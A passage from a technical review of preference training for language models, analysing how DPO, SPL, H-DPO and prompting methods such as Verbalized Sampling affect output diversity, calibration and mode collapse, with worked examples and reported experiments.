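| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 1.156 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 1.105 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.110 | 0.91 |
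| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.053 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.050 | 1.09 |

Doubling both weights is the same as doubling β in ordinary training, and doubling α alone gives almost the same reward and entropy. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy is more varied than the reference model, whose entropy is 1.03. No β in ordinary training can produce that policy.

Flattening the reference model raises the relative probability of its unlikely responses, which helps when those responses are good and hurts when they are bad. At α/β = 2, a garbled sentence that was a millionth as likely as a clean one becomes a thousandth as likely. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same split for coding agents and emphasises the extra boost it gives to correct solutions that the reference model rarely produces. *Quality-constrained Entropy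 Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality, so there is no entropy weight to choose.

SPL also has a version that trains directly on preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ(α log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(ref(y_w)/ref(y_l))).

Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, but in SPL the starting weight depends on which response the reference model favours. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pair starts with about 20 times as much weight if the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats as if it favours the preferred response by the same margin. Early training therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the reference model's ranking. As in DPO, this loss has no finite optimum when each pair has a single label, so the exponents give the direction of the change but not its final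 size.

### Temperature for whole responses

At the optimum, SPL is equivalent to sampling from the ordinary policy with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. Standard temperature sampling instead works one token at a time, raising the token probabilities to the power 1/t and rescaling them to add up to 1.

Token-level temperature scaling and rescaling whole responses can rank the same responses differently. Suppose a model starts its response with X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. After X, one continuation has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each. After Y, one continuation has a probability of 0.85 and another has 0.15. The two most likely complete responses have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. At a token-level temperature of 2, the forty unlikely continuations after X gain so much probability that the first response falls to 0.09,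 while the second falls only to 0.32. Rescaling whole responses at the same temperature takes the square root of both probabilities before normalising, so the first response remains slightly more likely.

Like the position after X, every position in real text has thousands of unsuitable tokens, and a high temperature makes them more likely. If the chance of an unsuitable token rises to 0.5% per position, 63% of 200-token responses will contain at least one. No sampler can directly rescale the probabilities of whole responses, so SPL builds this rescaling into the model through training.

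### Variety against quality in chat

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They kept β at 0.1 and set α/β to 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. They compared these models with a DPO model sampled at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5.

They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured variety by embedding distance and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. They measured quality by win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, score from a separately trained reward model, and cross-entropy under the reference model. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature for all nine pairs of variety and quality measures. It also beat DPO with samplers that discard unlikely tokens for six of the nine.

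In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, DPO kept giving the doctor the same name and gender and using the same family relationship. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but broke down into non-words and fragments of code. SPL with α/β = 2 gave similar variety in readable prose.

Quality fell at high ratios, but SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11. It worked best somewhere between ordinary training and α = 1, the setting that should represent raters proportionally. GPT-4o mini's ratings of content variety fell at the highest temperatures, apparently because it rated poor text as less diverse.

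Every model used β = 0.1, so SPL was not compared with DPO at a larger β. The results show that SPL beats adjusting the sampler, but not that it beats changing the KL coefficient. In the three-response example, doubling α and doubling β had nearly the same effect.

Slocum and colleagues also tested political variety by collecting 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass questionnaire. SPL at a ratio of 2 and DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced a similar range of positions, wider than that of DPO at a temperature of 1, and SPL's responses were more coherent. The experiment did not test proportional representation, because it did not compare these positions with any population's views.

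### Hard and easy mathematics problems

Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with the Zephyr recipe to test whether a model with more varied outputs gains more from repeated attempts. They raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the value in the Zephyr paper, and found that this alone substantially improved problem-solving.

They sampled 128 answers per problem for 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 200 from the harder MATH dataset. For GSM8K, they defined difficulty by how many samples an existing Mistral model needed to find the answer. Easy problems took at most 4 samples and hard ones more than 64. For MATH, they used the dataset's own difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one sample and with 128.

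| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
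| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

On hard GSM8K problems, SPL at a ratio of 1.1 had a solve rate almost 10 percentage points higher than plain DPO's with 128 samples, and it needed only 84 samples to match DPO's result. Plain DPO did better on easy and medium GSM8K problems at both sample sizes. On a single attempt at an easy problem, the flatter policies were about 10 points worse.

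SPL solved more of the hard GSM8K problems than DPO because its correct answers were spread more evenly across them, even though fewer of its individual answers were correct (1.24% against 1.43%). If DPO had had a 1.43% chance per attempt on every hard problem, 128 attempts at each would have solved 84% of them. It solved only 49%, so its correct answers must have been concentrated on some of the problems. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions also duplicated earlier ones. SPL produced 17% more unique solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

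The benefit depended on choosing the right ratio. A ratio of 1.2 did worse than plain DPO on hard GSM8K problems but did best on hard MATH problems. The advantage also shrank with min-p sampling, a better sampler that discards tokens much less likely than the top one. With min-p, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

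When a calibrated model gives answers 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They had the model start its response with the letter of its answer and compared its probabilities for A, B, C and D with the correct answers.

DPO made calibration worse than after supervised fine-tuning. SPL improved calibration as the ratio rose, eventually beyond the supervised model's level, without reducing accuracy. At ratios slightly above 1, SPL was both more accurate and better calibrated than DPO.

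This result supports the prediction that ordinary preference training makes models overconfident, but it is weaker evidence for rescaling whole responses. Each answer is a single letter, so token-level temperature can correct the overconfidence too, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. Being calibrated about facts also differs from reproducing the raters' split on a question of taste.

### Sharpening on purpose with H-DPO

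The same split can make a model sharper. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) set the entropy weight slightly below the cross-entropy weight and called the method H-DPO. Their α is the ratio Slocum and colleagues write as α/β, so the two papers' settings can be compared.

The motivation for H-DPO was that a KL penalty can spread a policy over regions the reference model avoids. The paper fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two nearby peaks. The ordinary KL fit covered both peaks and the valley between them, while a ratio of 0.6 made the curve settle on one peak. A language model is much more flexible than a bell curve, so it need not fill the valley. The better argument for sharpening is that users often sample at temperatures below 1 anyway, and H-DPO builds this sharpening into the training objective.

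Omura and colleagues trained the Zephyr starting model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. They tested it on GSM8K, on the programming problems in HumanEval, on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Entropy is measured per token at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Ratio | β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
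|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.01 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.009 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.5 | – |

Ratios of 0.9 and 0.95 improved all four scores, though the gains on GSM8K were about the size of the reported errors. The scores come from sampling at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so the gains can't come from less random sampling, and H-DPO must have changed which tokens were most likely.

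The last row is an informative control. H-DPO with a ratio of 0.9 and β = 0.01 has an entropy weight of 0.009, so at the optimum it amplifies rewards exactly as much as DPO with β = 0.009, but it also raises the reference probabilities to the power 1/0.9. H-DPO scored higher on every task, which suggests that sharpening the reference model helped in a way that lowering β did not. This comparison covers only one pair of settings, and a larger β might also have improved DPO.

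Llama-3.2-1B gave weaker results. At a ratio of 0.9, its IFEval score rose from 22.6 to 23.7, but its HumanEval score fell from 2.7 to 0.6. Its GSM8K score rose at 0.95 and fell at 0.9. The model was so poor at mathematics and programming that the HumanEval and GSM8K differences are weak evidence of the ratio's effect.

With repeated attempts at GSM8K, lower ratios generally did better. This need not conflict with SPL's advantage on the same dataset, which was confined to hard problems. Plain DPO beat SPL on the rest, and Omura and colleagues averaged over all difficulties. They also varied the sampling temperature. DPO usually did best at a temperature of 0.5, while a ratio of 0.8 did best at 1 when the number of attempts was large. A sharply trained model can therefore still supply useful variety if the user raises the temperature. On HumanEval, where a problem can have many correct programs,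 a ratio of 1.1 was best beyond 100 attempts. Both papers find that flattening the policy helps most when there are many attempts and the model's usual approach is likely to fail.

### How much disagreement is noise?

Raters of HH-RLHF disagree on 37% of comparisons. Much of this may be random error, which Slocum and colleagues give as a reason not to match the raters' split. If every rater prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, the votes split 80 to 20. A policy that matched this split would give the worse response in a fifth of its samples, while a small β would remove that response, much as a majority vote does.

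The argument justifies a small β only if the underlying preference is nearly unanimous or the error rate is very high. Suppose that true preferences split 80 to 20 and raters record the wrong choice 10% of the time. The recorded split is then 74 to 26, and with equal reference probabilities a β of about 0.75 restores the true one. An error rate of 30% would require a β of 0.35. To justify β = 0.1, raters would have to record the wrong choice 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

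Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the responses explain only a minority of disagreements. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per pair. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Errors, such as false statements that some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Response length played a part in 38% and 44% respectively, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. With a small β, a policy trained on such votes settles on one length or one reading of the prompt, although many raters wanted another.

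These figures may understate noise. The researchers used their own judgement to identify the causes of disagreement, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples. They also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where random choices are probably most common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "much better" judgements were more consistent than their "slightly better" ones, which were so unreliable that the researchers dropped them from later tests.

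Favouring the majority helps only if raters' errors cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often do not, because some raters have no settled view and respond to wording or presentation order. In two datasets of human feedback, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But these raters may also hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them would silence a minority instead of correcting an error. If a shared bias, such as a liking for familiar text, raises the recorded support for a response from a true 45% to 55%, β = 0.1 raises the probability of that wrong response to 88%.

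A single α or β cannot separate careless mistakes from real differences in taste, because it applies the same exponent to both. The reward model could separate them if it predicted how much raters disagree as well as which response they prefer. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, and these were better than standard ones at telling which pairs raters disagreed on. A developer could then train the model to favour one response less strongly where raters disagree, while still training it firmly against clear mistakes.

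## When raters favour typical text: sharpening of the reference model

Raters may share a preference for familiar text, and a small β amplifies it like any other preference. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They define typical text as text that is probable under a base model, which has had only pretraining. The idea has some support from psychology experiments, which have found that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. In preference training, the bias would favour responses that are already probable under the reference model, so the policy could become sharper than the reference model even when raters see no difference in quality.

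### The reference model raised to a power

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = q(y) + α log ref(y).

Here q(y) is the true quality of a response, and α is the typicality weight, which is positive if raters favour probable text. SPL and H-DPO use α for something else. The full model also has a noise term, which cancels because it depends only on the prompt.

The optimal policy multiplies ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β). The typicality part of that factor, exp(α log ref(y)/β), is the same as ref(y)^(α/β), so

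target(y) = ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z.

When two responses earn equal rewards, training leaves the reference odds between them unchanged. But raters' bias towards typical text gives a higher reward to whichever of two equally good responses is more probable under the reference model, so training raises the reference odds between them to the power 1 + α/β. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker. It matters most for tasks such as writing jokes and stories, where many responses are about equally good.

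The table applies the formula to the three responses from the first section, assuming that they have equal true quality and that α is 0.57, one of the paper's estimates.

| β | Exponent | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 58 | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

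At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 1.7 to 31, though A is no better than B. A larger β weakens the effect but never removes it. Reducing the exponent to 1.1 would require a β of 5.7, and the policy would then learn almost nothing from differences in quality.

The bias can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose the true qualities are the example's original rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. B is better than A by 0.2, but A gains 0.57 × log(0.5/0.3), or 0.29, over B by being more typical, so A has the higher total reward. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the policy's average true quality from 1.05 to 1.04 to 1.00. The reference model's average is 1.04, so at β = 0.01 preference training has reduced both the variety and the average quality of the model's output.

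Typicality bias adds α to the cross-entropy weight described in the previous section and leaves the entropy weight at β. H-DPO deliberately sharpens a model by lowering the ratio of entropy weight to cross-entropy weight to between 0.8 and 0.95. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, typicality bias would lower that ratio to 0.15. A developer who knew α could cancel the extra exponent by setting SPL's entropy weight to α + β, which is 0.67 here.

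### Estimating the typicality weight

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response gets the higher helpfulness rating equal α times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities.

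They also fitted α on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher helpfulness rating rise when a response is one standard deviation more typical.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM-4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
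| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | All | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

The full set has a smaller α but larger odds because its pairs differ more in typicality. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats per token in the full set, compared with 0.6 in the matched pairs.

All four estimates of α are many standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But α may not measure a bias, because two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a muddled response is probably both less likely under a base model and less helpful. Length is another possible confounder, and the regression has no term for it. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more text precedes them, so longer responses tend to have higher averages, and raters often prefer longer responses.

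Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found an extreme case of the length problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored as highly unpredictable, at 6.2 nats per token, until they put the writing prompt in front of it. Zhang and colleagues' formula does condition on the prompt, but average probability is still generally related to length.

In the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested four more datasets: the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and checked how often the preferred response was the more probable one under five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, and was generally higher for larger base models.

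This evidence is broader but less specific than the HelpSteer regression. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, so some preferred responses may be more probable because they are correct. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and Skywork's from a mixture of sources. A human preference for familiar text can't directly explain GPT-4's choices, though GPT-4 may have learned a similar preference in training.

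### Why 0.57 does not fit the formula

The formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, but the regression multiplied α by the average log-probability per token. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.6 nats per token, their sums differ by 120 nats. Applying an α of 0.57 to the sums would give the more typical response 68 more points of reward, and raters would prefer it at odds of more than 10^29 to 1, compared with 1.42 to 1 in the data.

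A bias based on the average adds α/T for each nat of the total, where T is the number of tokens. Among responses of the same length, the exponent is therefore 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57, it takes these values:

| Length | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 |
| 20 tokens | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.3 |

An exponent of 6.7 would be right only for one-token answers. If A, B and C were 200-token texts, β = 0.1 would raise the odds of A over B only from 1.67 to 1.69. The distribution over shorter outputs, such as jokes, would sharpen more, so no single exponent applies to responses of different lengths.

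The per-token estimate suits the length-normalised DPO used for Tulu 3. The two divisions by length cancel, so for responses of equal length the exponent is again 1 + α/β. But Tulu 3's β of 5 gives an exponent of only 1.11.

The scale of the reward is another obstacle. The estimate of α is in Bradley-Terry units for one set of helpfulness ratings, and a developer who normalises the rewards also rescales α. A reward model may also learn a stronger or weaker bias than the raters showed, or acquire a similar one from another source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In positively framed prompts, the Llama family favoured words about agency and the Gemma family favoured words about relationships, and the log-probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same pattern. A reward model could therefore favour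 text to which its base model assigns high probability, even if the raters were unbiased.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured something close to this in five reward models, using 4,800 responses. It correlated each model's rewards with how probable a response was under one language model relative to nine others. Some correlations were positive and others negative. Their average size was only about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This is weak evidence about α, because subtracting the other models' scores removes most of what makes a text typical in general and leaves the style of one model.

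The formula also uses the same model to define typical text and to anchor the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but the reference model in preference training is normally a fine-tuned one. If the two models assign different probabilities to responses, the bias shifts the policy towards responses that are likely under the base model, which is no longer simply sharpening the reference model.

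It is safer to calculate from the odds in the data. When two responses are equally correct and one is more typical by one standard deviation, raters favour the more typical one at odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model. With rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies that response's odds by 1.42^10 or 1.47^10, which is 33 or 47. This greatly amplifies a mild preference, but the effect is small beside the reference model's existing difference in log-probability between two particular 200-token texts, which in this case is about 120 nats. The data establish that HelpSteer raters tended to find more probable text more helpful at equal correctness, but not that this tendency is strong enough to collapse a model's outputs.

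### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks the model for several responses at once, usually five, and a probability for each. It can ask for a random sample from the full distribution or only from its tails, for example responses with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this threshold makes the responses more varied.

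They tested the Verbalized Sampling prompt on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 topics for each and 30 responses per topic. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary requests for one response at a time. When asked for a joke about cars, one model gave the same joke about a flat tyre all five times, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes. Diversity rose 1.5 to 2 times as much for larger models such as GPT-4.1 as for smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini.

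Human raters noticed the difference too. They scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the study included a prompt that asked for a list without probabilities.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for more than 90% of the improvement on jokes but almost none on stories, where the request for probabilities or the rest of the prompt's wording seems to have mattered.

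The extra variety made synthetic training data more useful in one test. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Their accuracy fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

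Later comparisons have been less favourable to the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request to list all possible answers. With 200 responses to open-ended questions, the plain request covered an estimated 24.8% of the space of good answers for GPT-4o and 26.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Verbalized Sampling covered 17.5% and 25.5%.

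Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that a plain list often did better, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the number of responses per list and drew up to 512 responses per prompt, compared with 30 in the creative-writing tests.

Zhang and colleagues reported that Verbalized Sampling kept quality comparable to other methods, with some loss in smaller models. *Creative Priming* (2026) used the version that samples from the tails and reported a larger loss, with an AI judge's score falling from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Verbalized Sampling still gave more varied responses than the paper's own method on all four models tested, and combining the two gave the best overall balance.

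### Where the diversity went

*Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) attributes the prompt's success to relieving the pressure for a single typical answer. Its theoretical argument assumes a fully collapsed model, which gives one fixed output for each prompt. When asked for a joke, this model always gives the reference model's most likely joke. A request for a list of jokes produces the same list every time, but picking from it at random makes every joke on it equally likely. If the list also includes probabilities, picking according to them could reproduce the reference model's whole distribution.

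This last step requires a list of every possible response and accurate probabilities for all of them, so the proof shows only that such an output could exist. In one encouraging example, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states. The average of ten trials was only 0.12 nats from the frequencies of the states' names in a large pretraining dataset. But their diversity scores for creative writing counted every listed response equally, whatever its stated probability, so they do not test whether the probabilities were accurate.

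A completely collapsed policy can also produce a varied list. The first joke is in the context when the model generates the second, which lets it avoid repetition, so even a model with zero entropy can list five different jokes. It would list the same five each time it received the same prompt. Geng and colleagues found that list-based methods lose much of their variety when the model always picks its most likely next token, because variety between lists still depends on random sampling.

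The success of Verbalized Sampling therefore shows that preference training had not erased the alternatives. It does not show that the distribution of responses to a single request is still broad, or that typicality bias narrowed it. Amplified majority preferences or errors in the reward model could equally have narrowed the distribution without erasing the alternatives.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the two abilities in its title separately. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. Across five tasks of this kind, eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time had average errors of at least 0.43, where 0 is a perfect match to the target distribution and 1 is no overlap. Asking for a list of examples or for stated probabilities reduced the error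 to 0.03 in both cases.

These tasks gave the model the target distribution, so describing it may have required little more than copying. Jang and colleagues' test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real respondents. The error was 0.22 when they asked the model directly for the distribution of opinion, compared with 0.46 when it answered in turn as 100 people with different backgrounds.

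Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, gives further evidence that models keep the options but choose among them badly. The model lists options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting, and an external random number generator picks one. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the choices itself, the effective number of distinct responses on chat prompts fell from 10.6 to 5.3. The model tended to choose options from the middle of its lists.

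However, prompting does not recover all the diversity lost in post-training. In a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, Verbalized Sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some layers of the pretrained network back into post-trained models, then used the Verbalized Sampling prompt on all the models. Those with restored layers gave the most varied correct answers in all three families tested, so post-training had removed some variety that the prompt alone could not restore.

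Typicality bias may not have caused the loss, some of which happens without any preference data. Jang and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Mistral model was much worse at sampling than its base model, with an average error of 0.45 compared with 0.20. The model's developers say it had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's study comes closer to testing the theory's main prediction. They had 7-billion-parameter models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families write very short stories at each stage of training, then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the stories were. If DPO sharpened the policy towards typical text, surprise should fall at that stage. Instead, nearly all the fall came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when surprise per token dropped by 24.9% for Zephyr and 9.2% for OLMo-2. After DPO it was still 24.0% and 7.0% below the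 base models' level. Zephyr's DPO data came from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had found the bias.

The study used only ten prompts, and the other family's base model is an imperfect stand-in for the reference model. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with a large exponent. They are consistent with an exponent close to 1, which the per-token estimate gives for stories of this length at β = 0.1.

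The same models also judged which of two stories was better. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. This gives little sign that using small trained models to label preferences would make later models increasingly biased towards typical text.

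A more direct test would train two policies with the same β, one on ordinary preference pairs and one on pairs balanced so that the preferred response is no more typical than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their evidence that raters favour typical text is much stronger than their evidence that this preference causes mode collapse.

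## Training a model to answer 1 or 2: what happens when several answers are equally good

When every acceptable answer earns exactly the same reward, neither majority preferences nor a preference for familiar text can narrow a model's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues created such a case by rewarding a language model equally for answering 1 or 2, yet in nearly every run the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. They argue that under common training settings the optimal policy is itself narrow, so even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. This argument is strong when rewards differ slightly, but when they are equal, the optimum explains only part of the collapse and the rest comes from the training process.

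### What perfect training would produce

When the rewards are unequal, the log-odds identity shows that a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes one of two initially equally likely responses more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. More data or computing power would not restore the other response, because a policy that drops it is the correct solution to the problem the developer set.

GX-Chen and colleagues also give an example with 100 possible outputs and two peaks in the reward. The first peak has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The second has a higher reward, 1.0, but a log-probability of −5.95, so the reference model produces it about a seventh as often. The two peaks are equally likely at the optimum when

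β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

At β = 0.15 the first peak is still more likely at the optimum, by 1.3 to 1. At β = 0.10 the second is more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0.01 by about 10 billion to 1. The less likely peak has at least a quarter of the two peaks' combined probability only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. A developer could choose a β in that range for one prompt, but the range would be different for a prompt with other rewards and reference probabilities.

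When two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds as they were under the reference model. A simulation confirmed this, with one answer about 15 times as likely as the other both under the reference model and after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. They therefore use "mode collapse" both for narrowness that training creates and for narrowness carried over from the reference model.

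Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the inherited kind more favourably. When correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers as β falls towards zero. Of all policies that are always correct, this one is the closest to the reference model. Dymetman also derives the β needed for a chosen success rate:

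β = 1/(log-odds of the target success rate − log-odds of the reference model's success rate).

A model that starts out right 50% of the time needs a β of 0.45 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 10% needs 0.23. At β = 0.1, the model that starts at 50% would be wrong only about once in 22,000 answers. Lowering β further adds almost no accuracy at the optimum but weakens the pull towards the reference model's odds.

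### The 1-or-2 experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They prompted it to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to put its choice between two markers. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. The reward did not depend on randomness, so a model that always answered 1 could earn the full reward.

The experiment used 500 training steps per run, several random seeds, and β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Most runs reached a reward of about 1. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

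The optimum for this task keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. GX-Chen and colleagues say that 1 was the likelier answer but don't give its odds, so we can't tell exactly how much of the collapse is due to the optimum. If the base model chose 1 in three quarters of its valid answers, the optimum would do the same, with an entropy of 0.56 nats compared with 0.69 for an even split. Nearly all the lost variety would then be due to training rather than to the optimum. The optimum alone would leave fewer than one 2 in every 100 answers only if the base model's odds in favour of 1 exceeded 99 to 1.

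The differences between runs are better evidence. Every run had the same reference model and rewards, so the optimal odds between 1 and 2 were the same whatever β was. Yet most runs that collapsed ended on 1, others ended on 2, and one run kept both answers, so they cannot all have reached the optimum. A run that ends on 2 has moved away from the optimum, which favours 1. The base model's preference can explain why most collapsed runs ended on 1, but not why the runs ended so differently.

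### How training picks a winner among equals

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the odds change during training. They consider a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. The log-odds between outcomes 1 and 2 then change at the rate

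π(1) × a(1) − π(2) × a(2),

where a is the advantage, an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. The probabilities appear in this formula because the policy tries its likelier outcomes more often, and each try reinforces them. If both outcomes are correct, their advantages are equal, so the likelier one gains on the other.

Sinha and colleagues say the odds of one correct answer over the other grow exponentially, which makes collapse unavoidable. With equal rewards, however, this growth slows down, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of answers that are still wrong. Suppose a policy answers 1 in 30% of cases, 2 in 20%, and gives one particular invalid answer in the other 50%. The odds of 1 over 2 start at 1.5. Under the exact gradient, they rise to 2.3 when errors have fallen to 10%, 4.8 at 1% and 38 at 0.01%. Most of the collapse in this example would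 therefore happen very late in training, at error rates few real runs reach.

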